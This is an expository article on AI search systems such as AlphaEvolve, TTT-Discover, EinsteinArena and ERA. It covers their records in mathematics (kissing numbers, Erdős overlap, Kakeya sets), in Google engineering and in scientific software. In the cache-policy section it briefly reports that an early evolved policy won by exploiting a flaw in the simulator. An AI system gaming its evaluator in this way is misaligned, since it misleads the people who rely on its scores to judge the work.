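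Each touching sphere corresponds to an arrow of length 1 from the centre. Two spheres don't overlap if their arrows are at least 60 degrees apart, so that their inner product is at most 1/2. A computer can check AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres by testing all 175,528 pairs.

The test needs no rounding if the points have whole-number coordinates. If two points are at least as far from each other as either is from the centre, the side between them is the longest in the triangle they form with the centre. The angle at the centre is then the largest in the triangle, so it is at least 60 degrees. A computer can therefore check the angle by comparing squared distances, which are whole numbers and can be compared exactly.

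In a kissing arrangement, the directions from the central sphere to any two of the spheres touching it must be at least 60 degrees apart. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) uses numerical optimization from a structured starting point to fit an 841st sphere in 12 dimensions. It also describes 842 unit vectors whose largest inner product is 0.500901. The closest pair is about 59.94 degrees apart, which is slightly too close, so the lower bound stays at 841.

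The record in 11 dimensions stood at 582 for roughly 40 years. Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral candidate at Aalto University in Finland, raised it to 592 in a 2022 preprint by looking for highly symmetric arrangements. The same work gave 510 in dimension 10 and 1,932 in dimension 14. According to HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, AlphaEvolve overtook Ganzhinov only in dimension 11, where it improved his bound by one.

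The 593 record lasted less than a year. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents with different owners work on the same open problems. Every problem has a public scoring program, a leaderboard that shows the best solutions in full, and a discussion board. For the kissing problem, the score measured how much the spheres overlapped, so agents could compare arrangements that were still invalid.

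Several agents spent a long time refining an arrangement of 594 spheres with an overlap of about 0.156. Another agent then submitted a quite different arrangement with an overlap of 0.0119. An agent called KawaiiCorgi turned the remaining work into a least-squares problem, for which fast standard methods exist, and this cut the error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. By then most of the inner products were very close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1 (on the agent's scale). Setting them to exactly those values produced a valid arrangement.

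The site's developers then had agents extend the result, and the agents reached 600 spheres fairly easily. The arrangements from 594 to 600 all turned out to contain the same 496 vectors. A search that kept to whole-number patterns but allowed a larger algebraic system for the rest reached 604. Together AI, the company behind the site, announced the result in April 2026. Yang and colleagues still gave 604 as the latest step in September, and they report that another group of agents, The Station, had since produced exact 604-sphere arrangements and theorems about their structure.

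Davis had asked whether one more sphere matters. The numerical gain hardly does. The two bounds were 276 apart, and AlphaEvolve narrowed that gap by 1 and the later agents by 11. The block of 496 shared vectors is more interesting, because it is a feature of good arrangements that researchers can use to look for the next one.

### Erdős's minimum overlap problem

In 1955 Paul Erdős asked how evenly the differences between two sets of numbers can be spread out. The two sets, A and B, are made by splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into groups of n, and every number in B is subtracted from every number in A. The goal is to choose the sets so that the most common difference occurs as few times as possible.

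For n = 4, A = {1, 2, 3, 4} is a bad choice because the difference −4 occurs four times. With A = {3, 4, 5, 6} and B = {1, 2, 7, 8}, no difference occurs more than twice. Putting the middle half of the numbers in A works the same way for larger n and gives a count of about n/2. In any split, the n² pairs share fewer than 4n possible differences, so some difference must occur at least n/4 times. As n grows, the best count divided by n approaches a constant, which therefore lies between 1/4 and 1/2.

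Better splits mix the two sets in varying proportions. A step function describes such a split by cutting the range into pieces and giving the share of each piece that belongs to A. Peter Swinnerton-Dyer proved that every valid step function gives an upper bound on the constant. The evaluator only has to compute the overlap at a finite list of shifts, because the overlap is linear between them and so reaches its maximum at one of them.

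The catalogue page *Erdős minimum overlap constant* lists successive upper bounds down to 0.380927, which Jan Kristian Haugland reached in 2016. The table gives the later bounds.

| Result | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Haugland, 2016 | 0.380927 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 0.380924 |
| TTT-Discover, January 2026 | 0.380876 |
| EinsteinArena agents, by May 2026 | 0.380871 |
| SimpleTES, 2026 | 0.380868 |
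| Test-Time Memory Evolution, October 2026 | 0.380862 |

AlphaEvolve's improvement was tiny, and TTT-Discover's was 16 times as large. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover, which, unlike AlphaEvolve, keeps training its language model on the single problem it is trying to solve.

In each round, the system picks up to eight earlier solutions and has the model write 64 new programs based on each, 512 in all. Each program has ten minutes to produce a step function. The smaller the bound this function proves, the higher the program's reward, but a function that breaks the rules earns zero. The system then adjusts a small set of added weights to make the model more likely to write programs like the successful ones. Fifty rounds produce 25,600 programs and cost about $500.

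Standard reinforcement learning is designed to raise the average reward, but setting a record takes only one excellent answer. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt in proportion to exp(βR), where R is its reward and β controls how strongly the best attempts count. If 63 of 64 attempts earn the same reward and one earns 4/β more, that one gets about 55 times the weight of any other, or 46% of the total. When choosing starting points, the system likewise scores each solution by the best result it has led to, rather than the average, and adds a bonus for solutions it has rarely tried.

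The winning step function had 600 pieces and was asymmetric, while AlphaEvolve's had 95 and was symmetric. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also drew 25,600 independent programs from the same model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, without training it further or showing it any earlier attempts. The best program gave 0.380906, which still beat AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve had used older models, so the comparison does not show that its search loop was useless, but a newer model could beat its result by repeated guessing.

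The current lowest value, 0.380862, also came without training. It comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues' *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026), in which the model keeps notes on practical mistakes to avoid and on ideas that raised a score, and the system adds relevant notes to later prompts. This method used the same open model and over 80% less computation than training did.

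These records are the best results of a few runs, and a typical run does worse. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CURIO*, ran TTT-Discover three times with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and got an average of 0.380995. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported 0.380932 for that model. Neither figure beats Haugland's.

Together, the AI systems have lowered the upper bound by 0.000065. The best lower bound in the catalogue, which E. P. White proved in 2022, is 0.379005, so the systems have closed about 3% of the gap that Haugland left. No step function can raise the lower bound. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) addresses the lower bound by dividing the possible functions into regions and certifying a separate bound for each. In 12 of these regions, the certified bounds range from 0.3815 to 0.4619. No function in those regions can match 0.380862, which narrows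 down where the best one could be. A program can check such certificates too, once somebody has found how to divide the proof like this, but the certificates must cover every region before they prove a lower bound on the constant.

### Records that people took back

People overtook AlphaEvolve on a related problem, the second autocorrelation inequality, which concerns how close the convolution of a function with itself can get to a flat plateau. If a function gives the probabilities of one roll of a die, its convolution with itself gives the probabilities for the total of two rolls. Flatness is scored on a scale where 1 would be perfectly flat. A function that is constant on an interval has a triangular convolution and scores 2/3.

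The best published lower bound before AlphaEvolve was 0.8892, and AlphaEvolve's first attempt raised it to 0.8962. Other researchers soon reached 0.9015. Jaech and Joseph (2025), in *Further Improvements to the Lower Bound for an Autoconvolution Inequality*, then raised the record to 0.9265, and to 0.9414 by refining their step function on a finer grid. The second AlphaEvolve study reached 0.9610 using a function with 50,000 pieces, and agents on EinsteinArena have since reached 0.9626. Most of the effort went into optimizing ever longer lists of numbers.

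EinsteinArena's developers took 15 problems from the AlphaEvolve work, and by May 2026 agents there had set new records on 11 of them. Some gains were substantial. In the search for a degree-69 polynomial whose size varies as little as possible, the score fell from 1.341 to 1.281 (lower is better). Other gains changed only the seventh significant digit, as in the problem of placing 50 points on a sphere as far apart as possible. On the remaining four problems, including the packing of 26 circles in a square, nobody on the site had beaten AlphaEvolve's value. Bianchi and colleagues included some problems, such as one related to the prime number theorem, because people already had much better answers than the AI systems did.

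### Kakeya sets and a chain of three systems

In the cases so far, AlphaEvolve produced one object for one problem size. For Kakeya sets, Georgiev and colleagues asked it for a method of construction that works for infinitely many sizes.

The problem is set on a grid that wraps around. Each coordinate is a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime number, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by p. With p = 5 and three dimensions, the grid has 125 points, and each line contains five points and runs in one of 31 directions. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to find how few points such a set can have. Thirty-one lines with no points in common would contain 155 points, more than the grid has, so the lines must share many points.

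AlphaEvolve wrote programs that build a set for any given prime, and the evaluator averaged the sizes of their sets over many large primes, after scaling them to be comparable. One of the resulting recipes uses remainders of square numbers, which for p = 5 are 0, 1 and 4. For each value of the first coordinate, the recipe turns every ordered pair of these remainders into a point. That gives five layers of nine points. It then adds points to one layer, bringing it to 17, for a total of 4 × 9 + 17 = 53. For every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, the number of points is

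p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

Mathematicians already knew the first two terms. The improvement is in the remainder, which the earlier bound gave only as an unspecified multiple of p.

A computer can count the points for many primes, but this does not prove the formula for all of them. The team therefore gave the program to Deep Think, a Google system for long mathematical reasoning, which derived the formula and a proof. Comparing the formula with the recorded sizes for several primes gave some assurance that the proof was right. In one case, the team then used AlphaProof, another Google system, to turn the argument into a computer-checked proof in Lean. In that case, three systems took the result from a pattern to a checked theorem, although people chose the problem and passed the work between the systems.

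This chain broke down in four dimensions. AlphaEvolve again found a good recipe and Deep Think produced a proof, but the proof involved elliptic curves, and the number of points on such a curve varies irregularly from one prime to the next, by up to about 2√p in either direction. The team therefore had only an estimate of the set's size, with an error term of order p^(3/2), and no exact formula to compare with its counts. The proof was also too hard for AlphaProof, which could manage only arguments whose ingredients were already in Lean's mathematical library, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand, as they did in five dimensions. That was the limit of those tools in 2025, and general-purpose models have since written far more demanding proofs.

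The four-dimensional recipe was also close to one in the literature. After a simple change of variables, the two sets agreed everywhere outside a three-dimensional part of the grid and were similar inside it. Nobody had explicitly given AlphaEvolve the paper. Georgiev and colleagues think a person could have found the recipe through numerical experiments, but it would have taken a long time.

For the related Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve provided a starting point and Terence Tao finished the work. A Nikodym set contains, for every point of the grid, all the other points of some line through it. AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that Deep Think could not easily analyse. Tao simplified the surfaces by hand and used ideas from probability to obtain a smaller set than either AlphaEvolve or earlier authors had found. The result became a separate paper.

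### Finite structures inside human proofs

A finite object can sometimes complete the proof of a statement about every possible algorithm, if people have already built the rest. Georgiev and colleagues point to work in which Ansh Nagda and colleagues used AlphaEvolve this way on problems that are hard to solve even approximately. These include the metric travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and MAX-k-CUT, where the goal is to colour a graph's vertices with k colours so that as many edges as possible join different colours.

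Such proofs start from a problem already known to be hard. For two colours, for example, the problem involves large systems of equations, each specifying whether the sum of three unknown bits is odd or even. In some systems nearly all the equations can hold at once, and in others barely more than half can. Johan Håstad proved that no efficient algorithm can tell these two kinds apart unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

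One then replaces each equation with a small graph called a gadget. Suppose a gadget contributes α edges between different colours if its equation holds, and α − 1 if it does not. With m equations, the best colouring scores about αm for the first kind of system and about (α − ½)m for the second. The ratio of these scores is 1 − 1/(2α). An algorithm that always achieved more than this fraction of the best score could tell the two kinds of system apart, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee more. A gadget with α = 10 rules out any guarantee above 95%, and one with α = 9 gives a stronger theorem, ruling out any above 94.4%. The search has to find only one small graph, because the human proof extends the conclusion to all efficient algorithms.

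For the travelling salesman problem, Nagda and colleagues' gadget raised the proven hardness factor from 117/116 to 111/110. This means that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a tour within about 0.9% of the shortest. The best known algorithms guarantee only a tour within about 50%, and it is not known where between these figures the limit lies.

Gadgets were harder to verify than spheres because a program has to consider every colouring of a gadget's extra vertices, and with k colours each added vertex multiplies the number of colourings by k. The team also used AlphaEvolve to speed up the checking, then confirmed the final gadgets with the original slow method. Whether solutions to a problem can be verified quickly can therefore depend on how well the checking program is designed.

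Nagda and colleagues later turned to Ramsey numbers, where the finite object proves the bound on its own. R(s, t) is the smallest group size that guarantees either s people who all know each other or t people who are all strangers. If five people sit at a round table and each knows only their two neighbours, no three all know each other and no three are all strangers, so R(3, 3) is at least 6. In 2026 the team raised the lower bounds on five Ramsey numbers by one each, including R(3, 13), from 60 to 61. The evidence for that bound is a graph with 60 vertices. Checking it in practice requires a better method than listing every set of 13 vertices, because there are about 5.2 trillion of them.

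### What is within reach

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had spent enough time looking for. They think it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a new and deep insight. They accept that experts using conventional methods could have matched some of the improvements, particularly since AlphaEvolve did much better with expert advice. Its advantage was that it let the team move quickly through dozens of problems. They also suggest labelling some bounds "AlphaEvolve-hard" so that mathematicians know where routine search has already failed.

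The later history of these records fits that judgement. If a $500 run, repeated guessing or a finer grid can improve a bound, the improvement probably needed effort more than a new idea. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that even small numerical gains matter because each may rule out a family of approaches. That is possible, but we can't tell from a change from 0.380927 to 0.380924 which approaches it rules out. The case for the Nikodym construction is stronger, because it led a mathematician to a better proof.

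The kissing-number results that Yang and colleagues published in September 2026 are a harder test of the judgement. Their system, Qiushi Engine, is a group of AI agents that plan and revise their own research. It raised the lower bound on the kissing number in 19 of the dimensions between 25 and 55, and it described the problem in more than one way. In 25 dimensions, where the best known arrangement appeared to be full, it moved a layer of 552 points together, keeping the distances within the layer fixed, which made room for one more. In 38 dimensions, it added 288 points using the Leech lattice, which gives the exact answer in 24 dimensions. Earlier searches had used a different shell of the same lattice.

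The gains range from 1 sphere to 8,736, on totals of about 200,000 to 53 million. The ingredients are lattices and codes that mathematicians have studied for decades, so the results were arguably within reach. But people had largely found new ways to describe problems for AlphaEvolve, while Yang and colleagues credit their system with the searches, the mathematical analysis and the checking. Every bound still comes with a finite certificate that a separate program can verify.

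## Scheduling and other engineering problems in Google's data centers

AlphaEvolve's engineering results are harder for outsiders to check than its mathematical ones, because they rest on measurements of Google's own machines and software. Anyone can confirm that 593 spheres fit around another by testing every pair. The best-known engineering result is a one-line rule for assigning jobs to computers.

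### A rule for placing jobs

Every job in a Google data center needs processor capacity and memory, and a system called Borg chooses a machine for it. A machine that has run out of memory can't take more jobs, even if half its processors are idle. Engineers call this unusable capacity stranded resources.

Placing jobs well is a form of bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible. The problem is hard to solve exactly even when all the items are known in advance. Here each job is an item with two sizes, and Borg has to place it as it arrives. Borg scores every machine that could run the job and, subject to some other objectives, picks the highest-scoring one.

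An early version of AlphaEvolve started from the scoring rule that Google was using and found a better one. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. Novikov and colleagues give the new score as

−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Suppose that a job needs 9 processors and 36 GB of memory, and that four machines have room for it.

| Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
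|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 360 GB | 10% | 10% | −2.2 |
| 18 | 72 GB | 50% | 50% | −3 |
| 9 | 36 GB | 100% | 100% | −4 |
| 10 | 360 GB | 90% | 10% | −10.1 |

The job would leave the last machine with one free processor and 324 GB of memory that hardly any other job could use. The two fractions in the formula give that machine its low score, because they add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to much more when one is far larger than the other. Among machines where c and m are about equal, the ranking depends on c + m, and the machine with the most room to spare scores highest.

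The third row is odd because a perfect fit strands nothing, yet scores worse than a nearly empty machine. A common textbook rule for bin packing would choose the tightest fit. The formula did well on Google's mix of jobs and machines, but nobody derived it from a theory of packing, and another company's mix might need a different one.

The evaluator scored candidates by running them in a simulator of Google's data centers, using snapshots of past workloads and capacity. The team then tested the resulting rule on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and it beat the one already in production. Google deployed the new rule on all its machines, and measurements afterwards agreed with the simulator. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources.

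Trying AlphaEvolve's formula was fairly safe because Borg first rules out the machines that cannot run a job, and the formula only ranks the rest. A bad formula could strand more capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine without room for it. Google also considered using deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose the machine. The formula performed better, and engineers can read it, predict what it will do and debug it.

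Outsiders can check the arithmetic above, but they cannot verify the benefit. Novikov and colleagues published the formula without the rule it replaced, the simulator, the workloads or the calculation behind the 0.7%. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how good the old rule was, or whether an engineer with the same simulator and a few weeks to work on it would have done as well.

### Faster training for Gemini

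A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a particular kind of chip. Google trains its Gemini models on its own AI chips, called TPUs, and one important kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and details of the compiler. Engineers used to search for the best size again whenever the shapes changed, or write a general rule by hand, which could take months.

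In days, AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for how a kernel used to train Gemini divides up matrix multiplications. The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs, using half of the matrix shapes that the team had collected from the kernel's users, and the other half were kept for testing. A bad rule could slow the kernel but not make its results wrong, because the rule changes only how the multiplication is divided. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the evolved rule than with the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

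The two figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and has shortened their training, so an AI system is speeding up the development of its successors. Google uses the result in production. But the effect is small. A 100-day training run would finish a day sooner, and any further saving would require a new discovery. Ten separate discoveries of the same size would shorten training by less than 10%. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say each turn of the feedback loop takes months. A shorter run also doesn't necessarily produce a model that is better at finding the next improvement. The reduction in engineering time from months to days may matter more, since it lets the same engineers work on other bottlenecks.

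*谷歌AI基建主管谈*, 张's article on a Chinese financial news site, summarizes an interview in which Google's infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, said the company's capacity for serving AI models needs to double about every six months. At that pace, capacity grows by 1% in less than three days, so a single 1% gain is minor, although a steady supply of them would be significant. Serving is a different task from training, but Vahdat also thought that software improvements probably contributed at least as much to this growth as hardware.

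### A circuit and an attention kernel

Mistakes in chips and compiled code can produce wrong answers, so these projects needed stricter checks. In one, AlphaEvolve edited the design of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit and found a simple change that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. The software that turns such designs into physical layouts also found the same waste independently, so AlphaEvolve's contribution was to find it earlier in the design process.

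In the other, AlphaEvolve worked on FlashAttention, a standard method for computing attention, the central operation in most language models. It edited intermediate code that a compiler had already optimized, which engineers do not normally edit by hand. The FlashAttention kernel became 32% faster, and the steps that prepare its input and process its output became 15% faster. Both figures are for one configuration of one model running on GPUs. The evaluator compared every candidate's output with the original's on random inputs. Random tests can miss rare failures, so human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

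### What Google reported in 2026

In a May 2026 progress report, Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing TPUs. In it, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean praises a "counterintuitive" circuit design that went into the next generation of chips. If this is the 2025 circuit, the earlier description of it as a simple rewrite is more informative.

The report also covers databases, caches and compilers, along with uses in genomics, power grids and quantum physics. In Spanner, Google's distributed database, AlphaEvolve improved the rules for merging stored files. This reduced write amplification, the ratio of data physically written to data that users asked to write, by 20%. FM Logistic, an outside customer, improved its routing by 10.4%. Novikov and colleagues give almost no detail on how these figures were verified, but longer papers seem to describe two of the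 other results.

*ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) claims that AlphaEvolve found better cache replacement policies in two days, where people had needed months. A cache is a small, fast memory, and a replacement policy decides what to remove when it is full. *ArchAgent* used AlphaEvolve to write these policies and scored them in a widely used processor simulator. On public traces of Google workloads, the best new policy was 8.2% faster than the simple rule of removing whatever has gone unused the longest. The best earlier policy was 2.9% faster than that rule, a difference of 5.3 percentage points.

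The search ran for two days, while the months are an estimate of how long it would take to design a policy for these workloads by hand. On an older, heavily studied benchmark, the search took 18 days to achieve a gain of 0.9%. Gupta and colleagues asked the designers of earlier policies how long their work had taken, and concluded that AlphaEvolve was three to five times faster. These results come from a simulator, not a physical chip. People still had to check that the designs could be built, and an early policy had won by exploiting a flaw in the simulator.

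*ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) took on a harder problem, evolving prefetchers, which guess what data a processor will need and fetch it early. The team followed the rules of a 2026 competition, including its limits on storage and its separate set of evaluation workloads. After two months of search, their design was 0.3% faster than the winning human design. The advantage was larger, about 2 percentage points, for single processors with little memory bandwidth. The design gained little on multi-core processors, because simulating those was so slow that the team added them only at the last stage. This result is better evidence than an internal measurement because other researchers set the test and competed on it.

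The other claim is that AlphaEvolve's insights led to compiler strategies that reduced the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a very similar figure for inlining, in which a compiler replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Copying usually makes a program longer, but can shorten it if the function has only one caller or the copy allows further simplification. The compiler checks that each replacement is legal before the evolved rule decides whether to make it, so the rule cannot break a program.

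Across more than ten of Google's programs, the evolved rule reduced size by an average of 8.79% compared with the hand-written rule in LLVM, a standard open-source compiler. But Google was already using a neural network for these decisions that achieved 8.52%, and compared with that, the new rule reduced size by only about another 0.3%. Its main advantage may be that it is 143 lines of ordinary code, which engineers can maintain without running a neural network inside the compiler.

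Making programs faster was harder than making them smaller, because timings are noisy and each test takes longer. Starting from a rule that never inlined anything, the search stalled at a rule that produced programs 2.4% slower than LLVM's own rule did. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, also failed to beat LLVM from that starting point. It succeeded only after the team gave it the best rule from the earlier search, with a final gain of 0.61%.

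Gains were much larger on code that fewer people had tuned for the chip. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read, but the calculations are much slower. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* reports that a day of search on 100 TPUs cut the time for one central operation from 10 milliseconds to 4, and made two others 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. The largest single saving came from removing a needless conversion between number formats. The evaluator tested candidates on random inputs or a hidden test set and timed them on real chips. A programmer still reviews the final code before it enters the library, because automatically proving that two such programs are equivalent is an unsolved problem.

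### The Berkeley tests

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley tried the same approach without AlphaEvolve. They mainly used OpenEvolve, an open-source program built on AlphaEvolve's published ideas, with models from Google and OpenAI. Their 11 problems came from networking, databases and other computer systems, and many had a recent published solution to beat. Each search took at most 12 hours and cost no more than $20, not counting the hours or days people spent setting it up.

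One problem is to finish a job by its deadline as cheaply as possible using spot instances, which are spare cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less than regular ones but that the provider can take back at any time. The best published policy, from a paper that won an award at a leading conference in 2024, checks whether the job is keeping a steady pace. Whenever the job is behind, the policy takes any available spot machine, even one that will soon disappear, and each switch requires setup time. The evolved policy tracks how stable spot machines have recently been and waits for a better one if there is time. It saved 7% more on average and met every deadline in the simulator.

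Another problem is balancing the load in language models that consist of many smaller networks, called experts, spread over several GPUs. Some experts are much busier than others, so the system has to keep rebalancing. The evolved program sorts the experts by load and deals them out in a zigzag. With loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and four GPUs, it deals the first four from left to right and the rest from right to left, so every GPU gets a total of 9. Dealing from left to right both times would give totals from 6 to 12.

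A public program took 540 milliseconds to rearrange the experts, an unpublished one from a leading AI lab took 19.6, and the evolved program took 3.7 while balancing the load equally well. The lab's program already used a zigzag, so the idea was not new, but the models are unlikely to have seen that code in training.

OpenEvolve did not always improve on existing methods. For scheduling database transactions as they arrive, it only reached the best published method, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that the paper describing it was in the model's training data. OpenEvolve did find a better method for an easier version, in which the database can reorder a whole batch in advance, but that version had no published solution to compare with. Its result for compressing a neural network's weights was worse than the existing one. The reported gains also vary within the paper, which describes the load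 balancer as twice as fast in one place and five times as fast in another, and gives the gain for batch transactions as either 20% or 34%.

In a more systematic follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three open-source search programs on ten problems, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 3 Pro. They ran each of the six combinations three times, with 100 attempts at improvement per run. The table shows the human-designed baseline, the best of the six averages, and how many of the six beat the baseline.

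| Problem | Human baseline | Best average | Combinations ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing network measurements | 0.822 | 0.954 | 6 |
| Moving data between clouds (lower is better) | 626 | 690 | 0 |
| Balancing experts across GPUs | 0.127 | 0.134 | 1 |
| Placing models on GPUs | 21.9 | 26.3 | 6 |
| Reordering tables for language-model queries | 0.692 | 0.729 | 6 |
| Scheduling database transactions in batches | 2,725 | 4,239 | 6 |
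| Spot machines in one region (lower is better) | 101.7 | 95.7 | 2 |
| Spot machines in several regions (lower is better) | 92.3 | 79.5 | 6 |
| Improving a team of AI agents | 0.380 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Controlling network congestion | 69.0 | 115.2 | 5 |

The best of the six combinations beat people on eight of the ten problems, though picking the best one afterwards makes the method look better than it is. All six beat people on five problems. The spot-machine result needs the most qualification, because OpenEvolve did worse on average than the award-winning policy with both models, after beating it in the first study. Both wins came from another search program, GEPA. The first study allowed OpenEvolve 400 attempts instead of 100, which may explain the difference. A single successful run can therefore overstate the results the next user should expect.

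*Barbarians at the Gate*, by Cheng and colleagues, also explains which problems suit the method. The code being changed should be small and separate from the rest of the system, as in a scheduler, a cache or a load balancer. A protocol that keeps many machines in agreement is a poor candidate because it depends on how several components interact. Solutions should also be easy to compare and to check for correctness. A load balancer is correct if every request reaches a working copy of the service. Checking that a rewritten database query matches the original is harder, because no general method can decide whether two arbitrary queries always give the same answer.

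Each test must also be fast and use little compute, since a search may need hundreds or thousands of them. Weight compression could take more than 12 hours per cycle, and a test that trains a model on thousands of GPUs would need far more compute. So even within computer systems, only some problems can be tested efficiently enough. Cheng and colleagues recommend building better simulators, which would bring more problems within reach, but it is difficult to build a simulator that is both fast enough for a search and accurate enough to trust.

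### Science or engineering?

Some of these results count as science by the standards of computer systems research. Cheng and colleagues found that the main contribution of more than a third of papers at the field's leading conferences is an algorithm that improves performance. A policy that beats an award-winning one would normally be publishable. Cheng and colleagues also surveyed 31 doctoral students, who spent about 40% of their research time designing and evaluating solutions, the two stages that program search automates. The students spent the rest on work such as choosing problems, building test systems and writing papers.

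Most of Google's results are better described as engineering optimization. The scheduling formula works well for one company's jobs and machines but does not explain why a nearly empty machine would be better than a perfect fit. The kernel rule and the circuit edit are useful in the same limited way.

The cache work comes closer to a scientific finding. The leading policy on the standard benchmark was 9.5% slower than the simplest one on Google's workloads. AlphaEvolve started from that leading policy and replaced its central mechanism with a simpler one that learns every time the processor uses the cache, without waiting until data leaves it. Gupta and colleagues supplied the likely explanation, which is that data-center programs have deep chains of function calls, run many threads at once and switch between them often. For another evolved policy, they had to switch its mechanisms back on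 one at a time to learn which produced the gain. They expect this kind of analysis to remain a bottleneck, because the search returns a policy and a score but no tested account of why the policy works.

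## Scientific software scored against data

In June 2025 Davis wrote that the title of the AlphaEvolve white paper should have said "mathematical" instead of "scientific", because there was "zero evidence and little reason to expect" that the system would help any other science. "Zero evidence" was fair, since the published results covered only mathematics, algorithms and Google's own computers. But evidence against his prediction about other sciences appeared within about three months.

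That evidence came from a different Google system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which writes programs that analyse scientific data. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) present it in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, which *Nature* published in May 2026.

### How ERA searches for a program

Aygün and colleagues use "empirical software" to mean any program whose purpose is to score well on a measure of quality. A program that forecasts hospital admissions is an example, because one can compare its forecasts with actual admissions.

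Like AlphaEvolve, ERA has a language model rewrite a program, then runs and scores the new version. The programs form a tree, with each new version attached to the program it revises. To decide which program to revise next, ERA gives each one a number based on its rank and adds a bonus:

√N / (T × (1 + V))

T is the number of programs in the tree, V is one plus the number of descendants a program has, and N is the sum of V over the whole tree. In a tree of 100 programs with N = 900, a program with no descendants gets a bonus of 0.15, and one with 28 descendants gets 0.01. The bonus shrinks as a program gains descendants, so ERA eventually returns to less-explored programs, even if they scored somewhat worse.

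AlphaEvolve shows the model several earlier programs at once, while ERA shows it only one. ERA never discards a program, so it can go back to any of them. More importantly, ERA also searches among research ideas. The prompt can include a summary of a published method, a suggestion from another AI system, or an instruction to combine two methods. ERA runs a separate search for each idea, and the team compares the results. Most searches used the fast model Gemini 2.5 Flash and produced between 300 and 2,000 programs.

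A program that scores well on one dataset may have adapted to peculiarities of that dataset, such as a quirk of one laboratory's equipment. The team therefore ran the final test on separate data that the search had not used.

### Results against human-written methods

In the 2026 supplement to their paper, Aygün and colleagues give details of three of the six tasks they tried. The table shows the main comparison for each.

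| Task | Compared with | ERA's result |
|---|---|---|
| Combining single-cell data from different laboratories | ComBat, the best published method on the benchmark | Score 14% higher |
| Forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions | The official US combined forecast, with an average error score of 29 | Error score of 26 |
| Forecasting many kinds of time series | A public leaderboard on May 18, 2025 | Ahead of every entry, with a separate program for each dataset |
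| Labelling land cover in satellite images | Results in recent papers | Higher, with an average overlap with the correct labels above 0.80 |
| Predicting the activity of 71,721 neurons in a zebrafish | Several forecasting methods, including a video model | Lower error, with one program for the next time step and another for later ones |
| Calculating difficult integrals | A standard routine that got all of them wrong | 17 of 19 test integrals correct to within 3% |

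The single-cell task is the most thoroughly tested. Biologists can measure which genes are active in individual cells, but when they combine measurements from several laboratories, differences in equipment and handling can look like differences between the cells. Nearly 300 software tools are designed to remove these distortions, called batch effects, while preserving real biological differences.

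ERA ran its search on 20,000 cells from one dataset, and the team used another 20,000 to choose among repeated runs. The final test was a public benchmark with six other datasets and 1.7 million cells. Its overall score averages 13 measures on each dataset. Of the 87 methods that ERA implemented, 40 beat every published method on the leaderboard.

The best of them is a version of a published method called BBKNN, which links each cell to the most similar cells in every batch. ERA's version applies ComBat's correction before looking for similar cells. Adding the same step to the original BBKNN improved it too. Of the 55 programs that ERA wrote by combining two methods, 29 beat the leaderboard. In *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the referees' reports for *Nature* and the team's replies, one referee called the best gain modest and would have preferred a completely new method to a combination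 of old ones.

For COVID-19, ERA predicted weekly admissions in 52 US states and territories for the current week and the next three. Each forecast is a range of possible values, and the error score penalizes forecasts that are inaccurate or whose ranges are too wide or too narrow. ERA's error was about 10% lower than that of the combined forecast from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which is a strong result because the CDC forecast merges the work of dozens of expert teams. However, the team ran this test after the season ended, using data as of May 1, 2025, which may include corrections that forecasters did not have at the time.

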